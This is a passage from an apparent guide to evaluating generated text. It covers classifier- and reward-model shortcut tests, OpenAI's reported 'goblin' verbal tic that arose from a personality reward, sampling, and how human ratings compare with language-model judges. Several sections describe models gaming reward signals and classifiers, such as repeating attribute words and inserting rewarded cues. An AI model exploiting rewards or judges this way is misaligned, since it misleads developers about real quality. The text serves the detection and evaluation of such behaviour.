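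An evaluator can also let the classifier pick the words. Lee (2020), in *Stable Style Transformer*, did this to prepare sentences for style transfer. For a sentence x with style s, the importance of a token t is the drop in the classifier's probability when t is missing:

importance(t) = p(s | x) − p(s | x without t)

Lee's system deletes the most important token, recalculates the scores for the remaining tokens, and repeats. It stops when the probability of the style falls below a limit α, or when the share of tokens left falls below a limit β. For example, it reduces "when i was finally there, i was very disappointed" to "when i finally, i very". The method works with any classifier that outputs a probability.

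In the toy classifier, "delicious but the service was slow" scores 0.60. Removing "delicious" lowers the score to 0.31, so that word has an importance of 0.29. Removing only "slow" raises the score to 0.77, so its importance is −0.17.

Deleting one token at a time works badly on repetitive text. "Great great great great" scores 0.998, and removing one "great" lowers the score only to 0.989, so each copy seems unimportant even though the text contains no other word. With the limits Lee used in training (α = 0.7 and β = 0.5), the deletions would stop with one "great" left and a score of 0.82. An evaluator should remove all copies of a word together, which lowers the score here to 0.50.

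Deleting style words with a classifier can be more accurate than deleting them based on word frequency. *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (2019) reports that its classifier-based method removed every style word in 89 percent of examples and wrongly removed other words in 12 percent. The older frequency-based method removed every style word in 67 percent and wrongly removed other words in over 29 percent.

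A word's importance to the classifier doesn't prove that the word is a shortcut. Lee points out that in "these two women are professionals", the last word carries both the praise and part of the content. Deleting it removes both, and Lee's system then changed the sentence to "these two women are rude".

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this by having a language model rewrite the text, instead of deleting words, so that the suspect feature disappears but the correct label stays the same. A program confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the label still drops, the classifier was relying on the feature.

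They tried this on two sentiment classifiers, with 13 features that were strongly associated with a label. None had a significant effect, and the average change in probability was under one percentage point. This is compatible with the large drops that deletion causes, because a rewrite that keeps a review positive must leave or add some other positive expression, and the classifier can respond to that. The result shows that the classifiers didn't need those particular words, but they may still have depended on sentiment words in general.

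Rewriting is most useful for suspect words that are unrelated to the attribute, like "phone" in the Amazon reviews. Even then, Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect as an upper limit, because a rewrite can't keep everything else in the text fixed.

### Inserting a suspect word

The insertion test starts from neutral sentences, such as "the soup was hot", which the toy classifier scores at 0.50. The evaluator adds the suspect word, scores each sentence again, and records the average change and the share of labels that flip. The evaluator also inserts control words to measure how much adding any word changes the score. Adding "great" to the front of the soup sentence raises its score to 0.82, while adding "blue" leaves it at 0.50.

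A rise in the classifier's score for "great" is expected because the word expresses approval, but a similar rise for "phone" would show that the classifier is using a shortcut. The evaluator should also try the word in texts with the opposite attribute, such as complaints.

Some systems do little more than insert style words. One system in Lee's comparison on Yelp deletes the original style words and fills the gap with phrases from the training data. The classifier accepted 79.7 percent of its outputs, compared with 79.5 percent for Lee's own system, but its perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on the reviews was 3,258, compared with 185 for Lee's. On the Amazon reviews, the two systems again had similar classifier scores, but their perplexities were also close, at 5.4 and 4.5, so an evaluator who relied on fluency to detect insertion would have missed it.

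Developers often train language models on the scores of a reward model, which rates whole answers to prompts. They can run the insertion test on reward models too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model and identified six cues that the model might be rewarding. GPT-4o then added a cue to the worse response in a pair, changing as little as possible and keeping the meaning and quality the same. The paper uses these rewrites to train the reward model to give no credit for the cue.

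*DynaCF* (2026) works in the opposite direction, by neutralising cues like formatting, length, tone and stock phrases in the better response. It measures the effect on the margin, which is the reward for the better response minus the reward for the worse one:

Δ = |margin before the rewrite − margin after the rewrite|

Suppose the better response gets 2.0 and the worse one 1.5, a margin of 0.5. If the better response gets only 1.2 after the rewrite, the margin is −0.3 and Δ is 0.8. The reward model now scores the worse response higher, although the content hasn't changed. *DynaCF* sets its sensitivity score to zero when no valid rewrite is available, so a zero can mean either that the cues had no effect or that they weren't tested.

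### Comparing outputs to the same prompt

Inserted words can sound unnatural, and a judge may react to that. The matched-output test uses only text that the generator wrote itself:

1. Collect many outputs for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, separate the outputs that contain the suspect word from those that don't.
3. Subtract the average score of the outputs without the word from the average score of those with it.
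4. Average these differences over all prompts that produced both kinds of output.

Comparing answers within each prompt matters because some prompts tend to produce both the word and high scores. Suppose a question about a fantasy game gets ten answers, eight of which mention goblins, and all ten score 0.8. A question about tax also gets ten answers, one of which mentions goblins, and all ten score 0.4. When the answers are pooled, those with goblins average 0.76 and those without average 0.47, even though the difference within each prompt is zero.

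If answers with the word tend to score higher than other answers to the same prompt, training on these scores would favour outputs with the word. The word itself may not cause the higher scores, since answers that mention goblins may also be livelier in other ways. To test this, the evaluator can rewrite the winning answers without the word and score them again.

Juzek and Ward tested whether human judges also favor the overused words. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. Participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time, which Juzek and Ward call highly significant.

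The evidence is weaker than that, because the 4,039 ratings came from the same 30 pairs and from people who each rated up to 20 of them. A statistical model that allows for this also estimates the preference at 0.524, but its reported significance test compares that estimate with zero instead of with 0.5, an even split. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

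### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an odd habit to a reward, using a frequency test and then a matched-output test. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

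The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. They were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

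- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

The rate under Nerdy was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere (26.7 / 0.342). This narrowed the search but did not identify the cause, because the prompt itself encouraged whimsy and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, it tended to score the outputs with these words higher.

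That figure is the share of datasets with a positive difference. It doesn't measure how much a goblin raised the score, because a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. The figure is also more convincing with more datasets. If goblins had no systematic effect on the score, about half of the differences would be positive. With 21 datasets, 16 or more (76.2 percent) would still be positive by chance about 1.3 percent of the time, but the same percentage would be practically impossible by chance with 210 datasets.

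"Goblin" had become an attribute word for nerdy playfulness, much as "great" is for positive sentiment. A goblin in a metaphor is often a fair sign of a playful answer, so the reward wasn't entirely wrong. But goblin metaphors were easy to produce, and training led the model to use them far more often than the style required.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words with and without that prompt during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit rewarded under one prompt will stay confined to it.

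Later training could reinforce the habit, because developers often reuse a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If some highly rewarded outputs contain goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to write more of them, even without the original reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

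In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of spread in two small models. They fine-tuned each model on answers that always included "goblin", with "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt. They measured how often the word appeared under that prompt and others. In a second version, a KL penalty kept the model's answers close to the original model's when there was no system prompt.

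| Model | KL penalty | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The more a training prompt changed the model's internal activations from their default state, the more the habit tended to stay with that prompt. This alone suggests that a distinctive personality like Nerdy should have contained the goblins fairly well. But when Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt and then again under a personality prompt, the gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Goblins in general fine-tuning data could have had a similar effect on OpenAI's models. The comparison is loose because every training answer in the experiment contained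 the word, whereas OpenAI's reward only favoured it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's output dropped. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing them.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these fixes came too late for it. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it there. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction allowed mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons only when they were clearly relevant to the user's question.

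An instruction like this hides the symptom without changing what the model has learned. An evaluator should repeat the frequency test after a fix because a model that can no longer use one rewarded word may start using another, as with "conduct" in the translation rewards. A list of banned creatures also covers only those that somebody has noticed.

### Why single answers looked fine

Most of the earlier checks would have missed the goblins. OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. Each answer was fluent and on topic, and a single goblin doesn't lower distinct-n. The answers differed from one another, so counting duplicates would have found nothing. Paech and colleagues note the same limit in samplers that block repetition, which can stop a loop within one text but can't detect a phrase that recurs across thousands of texts.

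Small samples can also miss a change in how often a model uses a word. If a model mentions goblins in one answer out of 1,000, someone who reads 100 answers has a 90 percent chance of seeing no mentions. If the rate rises by 175 percent, that chance is still 76 percent. With 10,000 answers from before the rise and 10,000 from after it, the first set would contain about 10 mentions and the second about 27, a difference that random variation would rarely produce.

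The prompts also have to resemble real use. In *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a tester describes spending about an hour with GPT models without getting one "goblin" in basic one-question chats. Traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare models, showed the pattern. An evaluator who can't use real traffic should at least test each personality and system prompt that users can select and compare word counts across them.

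### Other tics in reward-trained models

Little comparable evidence exists on how common such habits are in the newest models. Wu, Li and colleagues reviewed sources up to October 2026 and found that most controlled studies covered older models, while reports on current ones came mainly from users who rarely gave full prompts and outputs. Some complained of tics, and others praised clearer prose.

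A tic can also be a sentence pattern. Paech and colleagues counted constructions like "It's not X, it's Y" and found them up to 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing. A count of single words would miss this pattern because the words are all ordinary. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the rhetorical figure of correcting oneself for emphasis, argues that training on human preferences is probably the main cause. It relies partly on earlier work by Juzek and Ward, who studied single words and did not settle the cause.

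Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports that the same study found early signs of overuse in some genres and underuse in others. These could cancel out if all genres were pooled, making the pattern look normal, so evaluators need to compare frequencies separately for each genre.

Rewards can also favour tokens that aren't words in the language of the text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write stories from its own scores and began inserting stray non-English tokens into otherwise readable English sentences. Its repetition score also rose from 11.5 before training to 13.6, while the score of a version trained with a different reward scheme fell to 7.5. Many word counters discard symbols and foreign characters before counting, so an evaluator should count raw tokens as well.

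## Reading samples and using human ratings

Automatic checks look for faults that somebody has described in advance, such as loops or duplicates. OpenAI's check for verbal tics, for example, included goblins only because a safety researcher had already seen the word a few times. A person reading a page of outputs can notice a fault that nobody has described yet, often quickly. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) left the output of simple, untrained generators out of its human study because the incoherence was obvious on inspection.

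To collect human ratings, the evaluator asks several people fixed questions about each text. Their answers provide numbers to compare with the judge's scores.

### Drawing the sample

An evaluator should read a random set of outputs from each system and the outputs with the highest judge scores. The random set shows how common a fault is, while shortcuts tend to be more common in the top-scoring outputs because these have the features the judge rewards most.

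Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs consist of repeated attribute words and have the 20 highest scores. A random sample of 20 would miss all of them about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), while reading the 20 highest-scoring outputs would find them all. The evaluator has to report results from the two samples separately, because every output in the top 20 is broken, compared with 2 percent of outputs overall.

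Judges that score from 0 to 2 often give hundreds of outputs the top score. In that case the evaluator can draw at random from the tied outputs.

A third method, sampling by the judge's own labels or scores, is useful for testing the judge itself. Gao and colleagues drew one random output for each concept, then added outputs from each of the judge's labels so that every label had enough examples. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) balanced its 100 outputs across the judge's five fluency scores. Such samples contain a larger share of rare cases than the full output, so evaluators need to reweight the samples' error rates before applying them to the full output.

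It helps to read outputs for different prompts side by side, because a rater who sees one text at a time can't tell that the same stock sentence appears for every prompt. Raters should also see each output in full. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, people compared 35-word openings while language-model judges read 1,024 tokens, so a loop that began after the opening would have affected only the models' ratings.

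### How many texts to read

If a share p of a system's outputs is broken, the chance that n random outputs contain no broken text is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Texts read, none broken | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

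Someone who reads 20 good outputs therefore can't rule out that one in eight is broken. One broken text among 100 raises the upper bound from 3.0 to 4.7 percent. The formula assumes independent outputs, so 100 texts from 100 prompts are better evidence than 20 texts from each of five prompts.

Comparing two systems takes many more texts. If 5 percent of one system's outputs are broken and 10 percent of another's, an evaluator needs about 435 texts from each for an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of human evaluation in papers on long-form text generation, found no paper that used this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to choose its sample size. The median sample was 170 texts, and 15 percent of the papers didn't report the number.

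### Where people and a classifier disagreed

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared PPLM, its gradient-guided system, with several others on sentiment, using both an external classifier and human annotators. To compare PPLM with another system, annotators read a text from each and chose the one that better showed the requested sentiment, or answered "both" or "neither". Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer was used.

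| System | Classifier | People | Human fluency (1–5) | Distinct-1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 52.2% | 19.3% | 3.54 | 0.37 | 42.1 |
| PPLM with reranking | 78.8% | 73.7% | 3.29 | 0.36 | 46.6 |
| CTRL | 96.6% | 76.7% | 3.54 | 0.35 | 37.4 |
| GPT-2 tuned for positivity | 77.8% | 13.3% | 3.31 | 0.54 | 217.3 |

CTRL is a larger model that takes a code specifying the kind of text to generate, here a review with a high or low rating. That may help explain its classifier score of 96.6 percent, since the classifier was trained on film reviews. The tuned GPT-2 was trained with reinforcement learning on human judgments of positivity. The classifier scored it about the same as PPLM, but human raters scored it 60 points lower than PPLM.

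Part of each gap comes from how the two scores work. The classifier must label every text positive or negative, so neutral text from unmodified GPT-2 matches the request about half the time, while people could answer "neither". The human scores also depend on the other text in the pair, because a mildly positive text can lose to a very positive one. PPLM scored 70.0 percent when paired with CTRL and 84.4 percent when paired with the tuned model, though the second test covered only positive requests. So the 13.3 percent doesn't mean people found only 13.3 percent of the texts positive.

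The figure may also be wrong. The paper's appendix gives the tuned model 26.7 percent, exactly twice as much. The main table averages a positive and a negative test for the other systems, but the tuned model was tested only on positive requests. The table probably averages its 26.7 with a zero for the missing test. The tuned model does worse than unmodified GPT-2 in the main table, but on positive requests alone, people gave the unmodified model 3.7 percent, so the tuning seems to have helped somewhat.

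Even with the higher figure, the classifier's score is 51 points above the human score, compared with gaps of 5 points for PPLM and 20 for CTRL. The sample had only 45 texts, but the 95 percent interval for the human score of 26.7 percent is about 16 to 41 percent, far below the classifier's 77.8 percent.

This model's perplexity of 217 was by far the highest in the comparison, which suggests odd or broken text, but its distinct-1 was also the highest, which suggests varied text without loops. Raters found its text about as fluent as PPLM's. An evaluator with only the two automatic scores couldn't tell whether the text was incoherent, unusual in style or short, and would have to read it.

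There is also no fixed rule about which warning to believe. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 combinations of models and control methods. The rank correlation with a language-model judge's fluency scores was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for distinct-1, calculated text by text. The main fault in the generated texts was repetition, as in "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which distinct-1 detects well.

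### Asking about one quality at a time

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, published in October 2026, had 23 people rate 296 responses from four steering methods and an unsteered model. Each rater saw three screens per response, in a fixed order and with no way back:

| Question | What the rater saw | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well written? | The response alone | Topic, truth, formatting, completeness |
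| Is it related to the request? | The response and the request | Writing quality, correctness, usefulness |
| Is the concept present? | The response and the concept | Writing quality, formatting, whether the concept belongs there |

Rating fluency first keeps that rating independent of the other two, because the rater doesn't yet know what the text was supposed to do. All three ratings used AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

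The wording of the last question strongly affects the ratings. According to the study, people who read AxBench's requirement of "natural integration" without further explanation marked down any concept that didn't suit the request, although steering is meant to force such concepts in. The new instructions explain that "natural" refers to how the concept fits into the sentences. An answer about tax that repeatedly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge could therefore get a 1 under the original wording and a 2 under the new one.

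Raters told to ignore writing quality, like a judge told the same, may give credit to text that just repeats attribute words. An evaluator who suspects gaming can add a final question about the whole text, such as "Would you accept this as a positive review of the restaurant?" Krishna and colleagues used a similar joint scale for style transfer, scoring an output 0 if it didn't paraphrase the input, 1 if it was an ungrammatical paraphrase and 2 if it was a grammatical one.

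Some attributes are unsuitable for untrained raters. Krishna and colleagues used a classifier to judge style because they thought crowd workers unfamiliar with the styles would struggle to identify them. The 2026 steering study excluded concepts such as punctuation marks because a text successfully steered towards commas looks just like a broken one.

Raters can also misread a clear question or stop paying attention, so the same study began with two test items. One repeated a sentence three times, and raters had to give it a 0 for fluency. The other was an unsteered answer unrelated to the concept, and raters had to give it a 0 for the concept. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either item, following a preregistered rule.

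### Blinding the raters

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote a text. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Developers have expectations too. The captions in *Plug and Play Language Models* describe a set of samples as fluent and sensible, but one sample, a text about a pizza restaurant that was steered towards the topic of space, contains the phrase "space to accommodate two additional space spaces".

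Hiding the system's name and shuffling the order are the basic steps. In the 2026 steering study, no rater saw two responses to the same request, so raters couldn't compare methods or guess which one had produced a text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), raters compare two responses. The instructions tell them not to try to identify the systems and say that equal scores are "allowed and expected". Without that permission, people may invent a difference between two equally good texts.

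Length limits cut texts off mid-sentence, which can give a system away or unfairly lower its score. Both studies warn raters about incomplete text.

### Agreement between people and language-model judges

Human ratings also show whether a language-model judge can replace people for the rest of the outputs. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared the two on 20 datasets and found that agreement varied widely with the dataset and the quality rated, so an evaluator has to check each question separately. Three studies of 2026 did this for the attribute and for fluency:

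| Study | Texts | Measure | Attribute | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | 296 | Rank correlation | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Macocco and colleagues | 1,200 | Kappa | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | 100 | Same label | 99% (sentiment) | 73% |

The measures differ, so agreement can be compared only within a row. In every row, agreement is weaker on fluency. A study that validates only the attribute score therefore leaves out the part that is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues did this for their SteerEval benchmark, where the score's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.86 overall and reached 0.96 for the most specific targets, such as a particular word.

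People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), six people rated each of 200 requests. The judge's correlation with their average rating was 0.80 for brevity but 0.44 for informality, on which the raters also agreed least.

Of the 296 responses in the steering study, 202 had only one rater, so one person's taste could decide a text's human score. When two people rated the same text for fluency, they gave the same score 71 percent of the time. But because 77 percent of the responses had the top score, raters who assigned scores at random in the same proportions would match 62 to 65 percent of the time. The study instead reports Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement less sensitive to such lopsided scores, which was 0.78.

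Disagreement can also come from the rubric. Macocco and colleagues' judge agreed least with people on whether a text followed its instruction (kappa 0.46). In 176 cases, people gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most of these texts expanded on the prompt without carrying it out. For example, a model asked to "explain a belief" defined the word "belief". The people and the judge had the same written instructions, and adding a sentence about such cases to them would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

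### What weak agreement on fluency means

A judge can detect every degenerate text and still have a low rank correlation with human ratings, so a correlation of 0.19 doesn't rule out using the judge for detection. Suppose a judge and a human rater both give every degenerate text a 0, and each gives the other texts a 1 or a 2 at random. The judge finds every degenerate text, but its rank correlation with the human is 0.08 if 2 percent of the texts are degenerate, 0.33 if 10 percent are, and 0.89 if half are.

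This probably explains part of the difference between the studies. The responses with a correlation of 0.19 came from steering methods at their best settings, and people gave most of them the top fluency score. Macocco and colleagues sampled from every combination of model and method, including some that produced little but repetition. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) similarly attributes a low correlation for one model to outputs that barely differed. In *Steering Without Breaking*, the judge matched people's ratings on 55 percent of the texts it gave the middle fluency score, but on at least 78 percent of those it gave the lowest or highest score.

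The judge in the steering study was also stricter than people. At least 107 of the 296 responses got a 1 for fluency from the judge and a 2 from people. Anyone who treated a 1 as a warning would discard a lot of text that readers accept. A 0 might still be a useful warning, but the correlation can't establish that.

The same judge did better at comparing whole systems. It ranked all five in the same order as the raters, because averaging over about 60 responses per system removes much of the noise in single ratings. An evaluator could reasonably use such a judge to compare average scores but not to filter individual texts.

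To find out whether a judge detects broken text, an evaluator has to check both the texts the judge flags and the texts it passes. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 outputs, and people confirm that 40 of these are broken. They also read 100 random outputs from the other 950 and find two broken ones, which suggests that the judge missed about 19 in total. The judge therefore found 40 of roughly 59 broken texts, or 68 percent.

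That estimate is imprecise, because finding two broken texts in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 0.2 to 7 percent, or between 2 and 67 missed texts. Reading more of the outputs that passed would narrow the range. Adding deliberately broken texts would also help, since *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) warns that a metric's correlation with human ratings on ordinary samples may be spurious and hide the metric's limits.
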